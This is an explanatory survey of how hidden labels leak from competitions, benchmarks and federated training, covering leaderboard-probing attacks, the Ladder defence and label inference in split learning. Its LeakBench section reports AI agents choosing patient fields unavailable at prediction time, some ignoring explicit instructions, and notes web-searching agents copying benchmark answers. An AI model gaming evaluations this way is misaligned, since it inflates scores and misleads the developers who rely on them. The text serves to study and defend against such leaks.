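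In each round, Whitehill tried to find the labels of a few images, at first four and later six. He gave every other image equal probabilities for the three categories, so those images added a known amount to the score. For the chosen images, he submitted probabilities that would give each possible set of labels a different score. Six images in three categories have $3^6 = 729$ possible labellings, so his program could try them all and keep the one that matched the reported score. After 98 rounds he had all 512 labels and a log-loss of 0.00000. He ranked fourth of 848, tied with several other contestants, without training a classifier or downloading the images.

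For the final ranking, Kaggle used a test set about four times as large. Whitehill gave equal probabilities for the new images and fell to 225th. He still beat 623 contestants because the larger set included the 512 images whose labels he knew. Equal probabilities for every image would have produced a log-loss of about 1.10, and knowing a quarter of the labels lowered it to about 0.82. He recommends ranking contestants only on cases that have never contributed to a reported score.

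### Rounding the score

A host can report scores to fewer decimal places. To see how much this helps, suppose a test set has 512 cases with two classes, and contestants get five submissions a day. The host clips probabilities to between $10^{-15}$ and $1 - 10^{-15}$, as competition sites often do to avoid infinite losses, so the largest possible log-odds are about 34.5. A contestant who doubles the log-odds from one case to the next for the cases he is asking about, and submits 0.5 for the rest, can recover the following.

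| Decimal places reported | Labels per submission | Submissions for all 512 | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 40 | 8 |
| 4 | 10 | 52 | 11 |
| 3 | 7 | 74 | 15 |
| 2 | 3 | 171 | 35 |
| 1 | 1 | 512 | 103 |

Each decimal place the host removes slows the attacker somewhat, but only the last two removals would matter much in a competition lasting a couple of months. Removing decimal places also makes the scores less useful to honest contestants. With one decimal place, a team with a log-loss of 0.66 can't tell that it is ahead of a team with 0.74.

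The host could also score only some of the test cases without revealing which. Whitehill simulated this with 2,048 cases in three classes, 512 of which were scored. The attacker first estimated how many cases were scored, then tested four at a time to find which ones were and what their labels were. The attacker got 93.6% of the labels right when scores were reported to five decimal places, 59.4% with three places, and 38.8% with one, hardly better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

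These results make rounding look more effective than it is, because Whitehill's attacker used the same probabilities and group size at every level of rounding. If scores were rounded to one decimal place, a sensible attacker would test fewer cases at a time and space the possible scores further apart. The attack needed 512 submissions, which would take over three months at five a day, so hiding the scored subset is useful combined with a limit on submissions.

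### Adding noise and choosing a different score

If the host adds random noise to the scores, the contestant can adjust to it. In the three-case example, a random error of up to 0.1 can't turn one score into another, because the possible scores are a third apart. If the error can be as large as 1, the contestant can choose log-odds of 10, 20 and 40 instead of 1, 2 and 4, which puts the scores more than 3 apart. In theory this works for any amount of noise with a known limit, but as the noise grows, the probabilities soon get too close to 0 or 1 for a computer to store or a host to accept.

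Aggarwal and colleagues measured the effect of that restriction. One submission reliably revealed 12 labels with noise of up to 0.01, 8 with noise of up to 0.1, and 6 with noise of up to 1, which was about as large as the score itself. An attacker who could make several submissions and allowed for the noise in each recovered every label at all three noise levels.

Some scores are easier to protect than others. *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Scores*, a second paper by Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, shows which ones reveal every label from a single submission. Log-loss does so with or without noise, for any number of classes. Squared error, the average of $(y - p)^2$, also does so when the host reports it exactly, but their method for overcoming noise fails on it. A confident wrong answer can add at most 1 to squared error, compared with an unlimited amount to log-loss,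 so the attacker can't keep spreading the possible scores apart to overcome the noise.

A plain count of errors reveals much less. If a contestant submits ten yes-or-no guesses and the host reports one error, any of the ten could be the wrong one. Aggarwal and colleagues prove that no single submission of this kind can identify all the labels. But a contestant who changes one guess and resubmits will see the count go up or down, and either way he learns that label. At five submissions a day, learning 512 labels this way would take 103 days, the same as with log-loss rounded to one decimal place.

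A host can also ask for a working model instead of a list of predictions, and run the model itself. Aggarwal and colleagues show that an attacker can get around this by submitting a small neural network that ignores its input and always outputs the numbers the attacker wants. They suggest that the host either release scores under differential privacy or randomly change some of the labels before computing the score, a technique called randomised response that the next section explains. Both defences add randomness, which makes the score less accurate for everybody.

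### Limits on submissions and labels nobody scores

Submission limits slow these attacks, as the table shows, but Kaggle's limit didn't stop Whitehill. A per-account limit, like the query caps described earlier, does little against someone who opens several accounts.

Most competitions therefore divide the hidden labels into two parts. Contestants see scores from the public part while the competition runs, and the host uses the private part only once, for the final ranking. Until then, nothing the host reports depends on the private labels, so no sequence of submissions can reveal them and nobody can use private scores to improve a later entry. Delaying these scores is a better use of delay than the delayed bans described earlier, since waiting a few weeks for the final result harms no one.

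The public ranking is vulnerable even when the host reports only the error rate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack. The contestant submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and takes the majority vote of the kept lists for each case. With 4,000 public labels, a random list gets about 2,000 right, give or take 32. A list that gets 2,030 right matches the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and combining many such lists strengthens the match. After 500 submissions, the majority vote should be right for about 58% of the public cases. It will be right for only about half of the private ones, because the guesses were made without any knowledge of the task.

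Honest teams can do the same thing by accident. A team that tries 200 small changes to its model and keeps whatever raises its public score will keep some that helped only by luck, so the score will overstate how good the model is. Blum and Hardt report that complaints about this were common on Kaggle's forums.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to report a new score only when it is clearly better than the contestant's previous best. The host chooses a step size $\eta$ and starts with no score on record. Let $R_S(f_t)$ be the error rate of submission $t$ on the hidden labels and $R_{t-1}$ the last figure the host reported. The host then reports

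$$R_t = \begin{cases} R_S(f_t) \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } R_S(f_t) < R_{t-1} - \eta, \\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here are five submissions with a step of 0.01.

| Submission | Actual error rate | Must be below | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.324 | (no limit) | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.318 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.307 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
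| 5 | 0.299 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The second submission is better than the first by 0.006 and the fifth is worse than the fourth, but the contestant sees neither change. With 4,000 public labels, he has to correct about 40 more guesses than he spoils before the host reports a new score, so changing one guess at a time no longer works. The random-guess attack is also less effective, because each list that beats the record makes the record harder to beat. The host therefore reports very few improvements, and the contestant has very few useful lists to combine.

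The mathematical guarantee follows from how little the contestant can learn. The reported error rate can fall by one step at most $1/\eta$ times, which is 100 times for a step of 0.01, and on every other submission the host repeats itself. Only a limited number of different conversations between host and contestant are possible, and this limits how closely he can fit his submissions to the hidden labels. Let $n$ be the number of hidden labels and $R_D(f_i)$ the error rate that submission $i$ would have on an unlimited supply of new cases. Blum and Hardt prove that, however the contestant chooses his submissions, for every $\varepsilon > 0$

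$$\Pr\left[\,\Big|\min_{i \le t} R_D(f_i) - R_t\Big| > \varepsilon + \eta\,\right] \le \exp\left(-2\varepsilon^2 n + \Big(\frac{1}{\eta} + 2\Big)\ln\frac{4t}{\eta} + 1\right).$$

The leaderboard figure is probably close to the true error rate of the contestant's best submission so far. With a suitable step, the gap between the two after $k$ submissions is at most of the order of $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. Under the random-guess attack, the gap for Kaggle's method is of the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with $k$.

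For test sets of ordinary size, the guarantee is weak. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of step guarantees only that the reported error rate is within about 22 percentage points of the truth, at 95% confidence. With a million labels, it is within about 3.5 points. These are worst cases. The method did far better in Blum and Hardt's own test with 4,000 labels, where the attack biased the score no more than the luckiest of many random guesses would have. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the theory with a randomised version whose error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. For a million labels, $n^{-0.4}$ is about 0.004 and $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.01, before multiplying by constants.

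Choosing the step is awkward, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically. The host compares the new submission with the previous best, case by case, and reports a new score only if the improvement exceeds the random variation in the difference. For yes-or-no predictions, the required net gain is roughly the square root of the number of cases where one submission is right and the other is wrong. If there are 100 such cases, the net gain must exceed about 10, so the host reports a new score if the new submission is right on 65 of them (a net gain of 30) but not if it is right on 52 (a net gain of 4).

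This automatic version protects the ranking better than it protects the labels. Suppose a contestant changes just two guesses and both were wrong. He now gets two more cases right, which is more than $\sqrt{2}$, so the host reports an improvement and he learns both labels. If he starts with random guesses, about a quarter of the pairs he tries will give this result. A host worried mainly about label theft should use a fixed step.

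Blum and Hardt tried the automatic version of the Ladder on 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition to predict the quality of photographs. It changed the order of only a few of the top ten teams, and the differences from Kaggle's ranking were not statistically significant. So the Ladder did no noticeable harm to honest contestants. The test can't show how well it prevents overfitting, because hardly any team had overfitted to the public labels.

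A contestant can weaken the Ladder by using several accounts, because the host always reports the first score on each one. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of hidden labels needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so someone with ten accounts forces the host to hold about ten times as many. The number needed also grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes eight times as many labels. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team. A new submission then has to beat the records already there, whichever account it comes from.

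### Labels that escape with the test inputs

All these defences guard only against leaks through scores, but a careless host can also send out the labels with the inputs. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (Grynets, Fedorchuk and Lyashkevych, 2026) reports such a leak in its own benchmark. When a company moves an old database to a new system, a language model can write a plain description of what the old code does. The benchmark tests whether other language models, acting as judges, can spot mistakes in these descriptions. It has 494 pairs of code and description, in which some descriptions are correct and others contain one deliberate mistake.

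Each pair's identifier originally contained the answer. It included a marker for "clean" if the description was correct and the exact type of mistake if it was not. A judge that received the identifier could have answered without reading the code. Grynets and colleagues replaced these identifiers with ones computed from the inputs alone and stopped sending any identifier to the judges.

They also wrote two tests to check that no label reaches a judge. The first puts a different made-up marker in every ground-truth cell, runs the whole evaluation, and searches the requests, logs and outputs for the markers. The second rewrites all the labels and runs the evaluation again. The requests sent to the judges and the outputs they return must match the originals byte for byte.

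The tests catch different faults. If a program sends the judge all the faulty descriptions before the correct ones, the judge could learn to answer from the order. The first test would pass because no marker would appear in any request, but the second would fail because changing the labels would change the order. If someone had already typed the answers into the identifiers, the second test would pass because rewriting the labels wouldn't alter the identifiers. The first test would catch this fault only if the identifiers were among the cells with markers. Grynets and colleagues avoid this gap by listing the few fields a judge may see and treating everything else as ground truth.

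Neither test can detect when the inputs themselves reveal the answer. After sealing off the labels, Grynets and colleagues compared three judges with a crude rule based only on description length. On 247 held-out pairs, the judges had balanced accuracies (the average of the success rates on faulty and correct descriptions) of 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89. The length rule reached 0.88, which was not significantly different from any judge's score.

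When a description was faulty, the judges named the right type of mistake in 84% to 92% of cases, which the length rule couldn't do. So the benchmark still measures a real ability, though not through a simple faulty-or-correct score. A host can check for this problem with little effort by scoring a few trivial rules before it publishes any results.

### Answers from the future

In forecasting tests, a label can leak if the program running the test releases it too early. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) examined a part of the Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB) in which models predict how people or countries will divide their future activity, such as which music genres people will listen to. Other datasets cover forum posts, cryptocurrency and farm trade. After each prediction, the program gives the model the true label to use in later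 predictions. On this task, simple methods that reuse past labels had often beaten neural networks.

Wang and colleagues give each label two times. The query time is when the model has to predict the label, and the availability time is when everything the label describes has happened. The gap between them is the shortest possible label delay. A fair test gives the model a label only after its availability time.

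On three of the four datasets, the program broke this rule. Wang and colleagues found that each label describes a single day about five days after its date, not the whole following week as the documentation says. For example, a label dated the 1st describes what someone listened to on the 6th. The program gave the model this label right after the prediction for the 1st. The model therefore had data from the 6th when it made the prediction dated the 2nd, which is about the 7th. A real forecast made on the 2nd could not use that data.

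On the trade dataset, the program gave the model all of a year's trade figures before the model predicted that year's trade, so a method that merely added up the figures got a perfect score.

When Wang and colleagues corrected the release dates on the three daily datasets, every method that used past labels scored 3% to 17% lower on the benchmark's measure of ranking quality. Scores for methods that used only past activity hardly changed. The apparent advantage of past labels almost vanished on two datasets and became a disadvantage on the music data. The order of the methods also changed, so researchers relying on the leaderboard might have chosen the wrong design.

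Comparing each label with the person's activity on different days revealed the error. A person has a label only if they were active in the period it describes, so on the correct day every labelled person should have some activity, and that activity should resemble the label more closely than on any other day. A host can run this check on any benchmark whose labels summarise events over a period. Storing an availability date with every label and having the program enforce it fixes the error.

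### Agents that choose fields containing the answer

People usually decide which fields a model may use, but some developers now leave this to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out many steps on their own. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents pick fields that are unavailable at the time of prediction. The agents had to build a model that predicts, usually at admission, whether a patient will die in hospital. The data also contained fields that the hospital fills in later, such as the length of the stay, the procedures performed and complications that developed on the ward. These fields partly record the outcome, so they improve the model's score on past patients, but they can't help with a patient who has just arrived because they haven't been filled in yet.

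In runs from September 2026, agents based on DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra chose at least one field not known at admission in 10 of 10 runs when their instructions did not mention timing. When told to use only what was known at admission, they chose such a field in 0 of 10 runs, though with so small a sample this is consistent with a true rate of up to about 31%. The instruction was less reliable in August 2026 runs with other models, where DeepSeek-chat still chose a forbidden field in 9 of 10 runs and GPT-4o in 4 of 10. Bao and colleagues treat the August runs as weaker evidence because they don't have the full logs.

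The agents were not necessarily trying to cheat. A simple procedure with no language model chose the same kind of field by adding whichever one improved the score most. Neither the procedure nor the unconstrained agents had instructions that some fields were off limits, and using those fields improved the score. Bao and colleagues call this reward hacking, but say they use the term to describe what the agents did, without attributing intent.

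How much a leak raises a model's score depends on the measure. In a test with artificial patient records, one model had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.45 with the forbidden fields and 0.27 without them. Another common measure, the chance that the model ranks a patient who died above one who survived, hardly changed. A host that published only the second measure could easily overlook the leak.

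The agents still chose the forbidden fields after they were renamed, but a filter that looked for suspicious names no longer caught them. Bao and colleagues recommend tracing each field back to the records it came from and checking when the hospital made them. If an agent combines several fields into a new one, the new field counts as available only when all its sources are. If the agent doesn't declare the sources, the check rejects the field. This seems the right approach, though independent clinical experts have not yet confirmed the dates or rules that the check relies on. When the check reported the offending fields back to the August agents, neither chose a forbidden field in ten runs. A developer who already knows the dates can more simply remove the late fields before the agent starts.

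### Models that can look up the answers

An agent that can search the web may find the answers to its own test. Benchmark publishers often post the questions and answers together so that other researchers can check their work, and people copy them to other sites. Someone who has reconstructed a competition's labels can post those too. An agent may come across the answers without looking for them, while searching for the subject of a question, and then copy them.

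How much this raises a score depends on how many answers the agent finds and how many of those questions it would have got wrong. If it finds the answers to a share $q$ of the questions and would otherwise get a share $a$ of them right, its score rises by

$$q(1 - a).$$

Suppose an agent finds the answers to 3% of the questions. If it would have answered 90% of those questions correctly anyway, its score rises by 0.3 percentage points, which hardly matters unless two agents are almost tied. If it would have answered only 10% of them correctly, its score rises by 2.7 points, from 10% to 12.7%. Such a leak therefore distorts results most on difficult new benchmarks, where a gain of a few points can look like a breakthrough.

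A host can estimate the effect by searching the agent's logs for visits to pages that contain the answers, then repeating those questions with the pages blocked. The host has to repeat each question several times because the agent's answers may vary. Blocking one website isn't enough if other sites have copies of the answers. A made-up marker in the answer file, like those Grynets and colleagues use, makes exact copies easier to find, but it won't help find a forum post that discusses one question and gives the answer in different words.

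Encrypting the answer file prevents an agent from reading it by accident, provided the host doesn't publish the key beside it. Keeping the answers on a private server and returning only scores is safer, but the host then has to prevent people from reconstructing the answers from the scores. Outside researchers also can't check the answers for mistakes unless the host gives some of them access. The host can also write new questions after the agent's developers have finished training and use each question only once, which costs more but leaves no old answer file to find.

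## Labels held by one business partner and used by another

Suppose a video platform shows its users an advertisement for a shoe shop. The platform knows who saw the advertisement and what else they watch, but people buy the shoes on the shop's own website, so only the shop knows who bought them. If the platform wants to predict which users will buy, the true labels are the shop's purchase records.

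The shop would benefit from a better model because the platform could show the advertisement to people likely to buy. But the platform could use a list of purchases to identify the shop's customers, who may not want a video company to know what they buy. The shop therefore wants to help train the model without sharing the list.

### Training a model in two halves

Vertical federated learning lets organisations train a joint model when each holds different information about the same people. One version, split training, divides a neural network between them. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works in advertising.

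1. The platform and the shop use a cryptographic protocol to find the users they have in common, so that both can match their records for each user.
2. The platform runs a batch of users' viewing records through its half of the network, the bottom model. It sends the shop the result for each user, a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. The shop runs each embedding through its own half, the top model, which outputs the probability of a purchase. It compares this with the true label and calculates the loss.
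4. The shop adjusts the top model. It also sends back a gradient for each user, which shows how the loss would change if each number in the embedding changed.
5. The platform uses the gradients to adjust the bottom model, and the two companies start on the next batch.

Neither the platform's viewing records nor the shop's purchase records leave the company that holds them. However, the shop can't average or shuffle the gradients before returning them, because the platform needs to know which gradient belongs to which user. The platform therefore receives a separate gradient for each user, calculated from that user's label.

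### What the gradients reveal

Let $p$ be the predicted probability of a purchase, and let $y$ be 1 for a buyer and 0 for anyone else. The gradient that the shop returns is

$$g = (p - y)\,\nabla_z h(z),$$

where $z$ is the embedding and $h$ is the top model's output before the shop converts it to a probability. The label appears only in the first factor.

For example, suppose 2% of users buy, and early in training the model gives everyone a 2% chance of buying. The first factor is $0.02$ for a non-buyer and $-0.98$ for a buyer. If the second factor is about equally long for both, the buyer's gradient is about 49 times as long. The platform can then identify the buyers by picking out the longest gradients.

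Li and colleagues measure this with the leak AUC, the chance that the attacker scores a randomly chosen buyer higher than a randomly chosen non-buyer. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. When the attacker scored users by gradient length on Criteo, a dataset of advertising records, the leak AUC stayed above 0.9 over the first 500 training steps.

Rare purchases widen the gap, but the attack also works on balanced data if the model's predictions are less confident for buyers than for non-buyers. This difference in confidence is common in advertising, because people with no interest in shoes almost never buy them, while interested people buy only some of the time.

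Gradient length can mislead the platform later in training. If the model gives a buyer a 60% chance of buying, the first factor, $p - y$, is $-0.4$. For a non-buyer given a 70% chance, it is $0.7$, so the non-buyer has the longer gradient. The sign of $p - y$ still distinguishes them, because it is negative for every buyer and positive for everyone else. In the networks that Li and colleagues studied, the second factor pointed in broadly the same direction for all users, so buyers' gradients pointed the opposite way from non-buyers'. A platform that knows buyers are the minority can tell which group is which. In a test that gave the attacker one known buyer's gradient to compare with the rest, the leak AUC was 1.

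*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an even more exposed design, in which the label holder has no top model and only adds up the partners' outputs. A partner can then read the class directly from the signs of the returned gradients, however many classes there are. This attack recovered every training label in all six datasets tested.

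Labels can leak even when partners encrypt their messages. *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks* (2021) examines partners who use homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. The attacker trained a model to work backwards from gradients averaged over a batch and reconstructed labels with high accuracy, although companies commonly presume that such gradients are safe to share.

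### Reading labels from half a model

The platform can also infer labels from the bottom model it keeps after training, because the gradients have shaped that model to produce embeddings that help predict purchases. In an attack by Fu and colleagues, the platform adds a few layers on top of this model and trains the result on a small number of labelled examples, which it might buy from its own employees.

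They tested this with two partners who each held part of the input, such as half of every image. The table shows accuracy in per cent, except for BHI, a set of breast-tissue images, for which it shows F1 scores.

| Dataset | Labels the attacker had | Attack on training cases | Attack on new cases | Full model on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 40 | 80.24 | 62.99 | 82.80 |
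| CINIC-10 (objects) | 40 | 72.06 | 54.40 | 73.69 |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 63.35 | 63.70 | 71.67 |
| Criteo (advertising) | 100 | 68.28 | 67.85 | 71.32 |
| BHI (breast tissue) | 70 | 76.14 | 75.19 | 83.40 |

With the same 40 labels but an untrained bottom model, the attack on CIFAR-10 was 16.98% accurate, so most of its success came from the joint training. The attack also works on people who were not in the training data, so a platform could keep guessing who buys shoes after its partnership with the shop ended.

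A more aggressive attacker can enlarge the updates to his bottom model so that it learns faster and the top model comes to rely on it. On CIFAR-10, this raised the attack's accuracy on training cases to 84.84% and lowered the full model's accuracy by only 1.41 points, which the label holder might not notice. On Criteo, it improved the attack by only half a point. The attack weakens as more partners share the inputs, and on BHI its F1 score fell to about 60% with ten partners.

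In *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that such results are largely an illusion. In their view, the bottom model learns to recognise features rather than labels, and the attack succeeds because the labels happen to match obvious groups in the data, such as the shapes of digits. To break this match, they changed the task on MNIST from naming the digit to saying whether it was odd or even. They report that the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' attack fell from 93.90% to 18.66%.

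Most of that fall comes from the way they calculate the score. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they divide the attack's accuracy by the accuracy of guessing, then multiply by the 10% that guessing achieves on ten digits. A perfect attack on the odd-or-even task would therefore score only 20%. Reversing the calculation gives

$$18.66\% \times \frac{50\%}{10\%} = 93.3\%,$$

almost the same as before. An attack that sorts embeddings into clusters also held steady, at 85.5% before the change and 85.0% after it. That attack did fall to the level of guessing on photographs of house numbers, so the objection has some force there. But the results of Fu and colleagues also count against it. Their attack was 17 points more accurate on CIFAR-10's training images than on new ones, and a bottom model that had learned only general features would have little reason to favour the training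 images.

Liu and colleagues' defence is more useful than their argument. They move the point where the network is split so that the label holder runs more of it and the attacker runs less. Moving the split by three layers cut the accuracy of Fu and colleagues' attack from 52.75% to 26.48% on CINIC-10 and from 83.94% to 64.53% on the house-number dataset, with almost no change in the full model's accuracy. On MNIST, the attack still recovered 93.90% of the labels. The change may also expose more of the platform's data, because the shop receives embeddings that have been processed less.

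### Disguising the gradients

The shop can add random noise to each gradient before returning it. The gradients of buyers and non-buyers lie close to a single line and point in opposite directions along it. Spreading noise equally in all directions is therefore inefficient, because noise in any other direction disrupts training without hiding which way a gradient points.

Li and colleagues designed a method called Marvell that concentrates noise along this line. It chooses different noise for buyers and non-buyers so that, within a fixed noise budget, the two groups of gradients look as similar as possible. If $D$ measures how far apart the two groups remain (the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in both directions), then for $D$ below 4 no method of scoring a single gradient can have a leak AUC above

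$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2} - \frac{D}{8}.$$

At $D = 0.04$ the limit is 0.595, slightly better than guessing. On skin-cancer images, the direction attack still had a leak AUC above 0.9 with a large amount of equal noise, while Marvell reduced it to about 0.6, and to about 0.5 with more noise. More noise also slows training and can make the model worse. The limit applies to one gradient at a time, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a platform could learn more by combining a user's gradients from many rounds.

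Gradient noise works less well against an attacker who uses the bottom model. Fu and colleagues tried several ways of distorting gradients on CIFAR-10, where the full model's accuracy was 81% without them. Mixing noise with omitted values reduced their more aggressive attack to about 25% accuracy, but also reduced the full model's accuracy to about 40%. Coarse rounding that weakened the attack to a similar level reduced the full model's accuracy to about 60%. This loss of accuracy is hard to avoid because a bottom model that helps the shop predict purchases also helps the platform infer them.

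*Vertical Federated Learning* (2022), a literature review, reports that Sun and colleagues later recovered labels from embeddings even when the label holder had distorted the gradients. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) also describes an embedding attack that still works against Marvell.

*LADSG* (Yan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tries to protect both the gradients and the bottom model. The label holder trains on softened labels from a helper model, which gives most of the weight to the most likely class and splits the rest among the next few. A label might become 0.8 for "cat", 0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer". The label holder also replaces each gradient with a random one that resembles it, and discards unusually large gradients in case someone is manipulating the training.

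Yan and colleagues report that, in their own tests, LADSG reduced attack success by up to 60% and accuracy by less than 5%. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 27.0% with the whole system, 29.0% with only the substituted gradients and 32.5% with only the softened labels, so the whole system did only slightly better than substituted gradients alone.

LADSG may not work well against a determined attacker. Its filter checks gradients that partners upload, but in split training the platform uploads embeddings and enlarges its gradients privately. The softened label still gives the most weight to the helper model's prediction, which an attacker could use as a substitute label. Yan and colleagues tested LADSG against only the three attacks from Fu and colleagues, none of which adapts to the defence.

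No later study seems to have attacked LADSG, though researchers continue to develop new attacks on split training. *LEA* (2026) proposes one and compares it with earlier ones, including a gradient attack that requires the attacker to know only how common each label is.

### Randomised response

Instead of disguising the gradients, the shop can change some of the labels at random before training starts. This is randomised response. With $K$ classes, the shop keeps the true label with probability

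$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + K - 1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other classes at random. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise.

| $\varepsilon$ | Labels kept, two classes | Labels kept, ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 69.1% |

The platform then learns only the altered labels, even if it reads the gradients perfectly. The shop can also deny any single purchase, because at $\varepsilon = 1$ more than a quarter of non-buyers are labeled as buyers.

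Randomised response satisfies label differential privacy, which Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, define as follows. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's label. A training method $M$ is private in this sense if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

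(A looser version adds a small constant to the right-hand side.) Ordinary differential privacy hides a person's whole record. The version for labels hides only the label and assumes that the rest of the record is public or harmless, which makes it easier to train an accurate model.

The cost is high when the label is rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 users bought shoes.

| | $\varepsilon = 1$ | $\varepsilon = 3$ |
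|---|---|---|
| Users labelled as buyers | 2,782 | 655 |
| Share of them who really bought | 5% | 29% |
| Platform's estimate of total purchases | 200, give or take 96 | 200, give or take 23 |

The platform knows how often the shop changes labels, so it can correct for the changes and estimate the total. It can find patterns across many users in the same way, but it needs far more users than it would with true labels.

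The shop must also alter each label only once and reuse the result. If it drew fresh noise at $\varepsilon = 1$ every time it used a label, a platform that saw 21 versions of that label could pick the most common value and be right about 99% of the time.

### Reports on advertising sales

Advertisers and platforms often rely on reports from the customer's phone or browser instead of training a model together. The phone or browser records that an advertisement led to a sale and later sends the advertising company a short report. Apple and Google have each designed reports that limit what the company learns about any one customer.

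Apple's SKAdNetwork reports the results of advertisements for iPhone apps. In version 4, an app can use a number from 0 to 63 to describe what a new customer did. If too few people responded to the advertisement, Apple replaces the number with a coarse value ("low", "medium" or "high") or leaves it out, but it does not add false values. The phone waits a random 24 to 48 hours after the measurement period ends before sending the first report. It can send two later reports, which contain only coarse values.

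If a report arrived seconds after a sale, the company could match it to the one user who had clicked the advertisement just before. A random delay of a day or more mixes that report with many others. This purpose differs from that of the delayed bans described earlier.

Google's Attribution Reporting, for Chrome and Android, combined all three protections. In its standard browser settings, a click on an advertisement could produce up to three reports, each with one of eight values, sent at the end of one of three periods lasting up to 30 days. This allowed 2,925 different outcomes, including no report at all. Chrome then applied randomised response with $\varepsilon = 14$, so it kept the true outcome with probability

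$$\frac{e^{14}}{e^{14} + 2{,}924} \approx 99.76\%.$$

Even this small amount of noise matters because sales are rare. If 200 of 10,000 clicks led to a sale, about 24 of the other 9,800 would produce a false report of a sale, so roughly one in nine reported buyers would have bought nothing. A company could still be fairly confident about any particular customer. Google also offered summary reports, which added noise to totals instead of individual outcomes.

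Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire Attribution Reporting in Chrome and Android, citing low adoption of this and related tools. Apple introduced AdAttributionKit, which works alongside SKAdNetwork, in 2024 and was still adding features to it in 2025.

### Labels that the features already predict

Label differential privacy does not stop a platform from using its own data to guess a likely purchase. If a user has spent a month watching videos about marathon training, a model trained on other people's purchases may correctly predict that she will buy running shoes, whatever the shop does to her own label.

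Wu and colleagues give a strong example on CIFAR-10, using a training method that protects the labels with very strong noise ($\varepsilon = 0.1$). When the method started from a model pretrained on other images, the finished model was 87.6% accurate on new images and gave the correct label for 86.9% of the training images. Without pretraining, both figures were below 16%. The pretrained model was predicting the labels from the images, with very little help from the private labels.

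They prove that no value of $\varepsilon$ above zero can guarantee that an attacker will get fewer than 100% of the labels right, since the features might determine the label completely. What label differential privacy limits is the attacker's advantage over someone who makes the best possible guess from the features alone. This advantage is at most

$$1 - \frac{2}{1 + e^{\varepsilon}},$$

or 5 percentage points at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 46 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 91 at $\varepsilon = 3$. On a large set of Criteo's advertising records, an attack got nearly 97% of labels right and still had a negative advantage at moderate values of $\varepsilon$. Clicks are rare enough that guessing "no click" for everyone is usually right.

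The same reasoning helps explain a result from Sun and colleagues that Wu and colleagues cite. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the party with the features could still infer labels with an AUC of 0.75. The highest possible AUC from one person's protected label alone is 0.62 at that setting, so the rest must come from the features and from patterns learned across many people.

This standard protects the shop's customers better than it protects the shop. It guarantees a customer that her own purchase has little effect on what the platform can infer about her. But the platform needed labels to make the best possible guess, and here the shop supplied them. If the shop wants to keep secret what kind of person buys its shoes, adding noise to individual labels won't help, because the shop agreed to help the platform learn that pattern.
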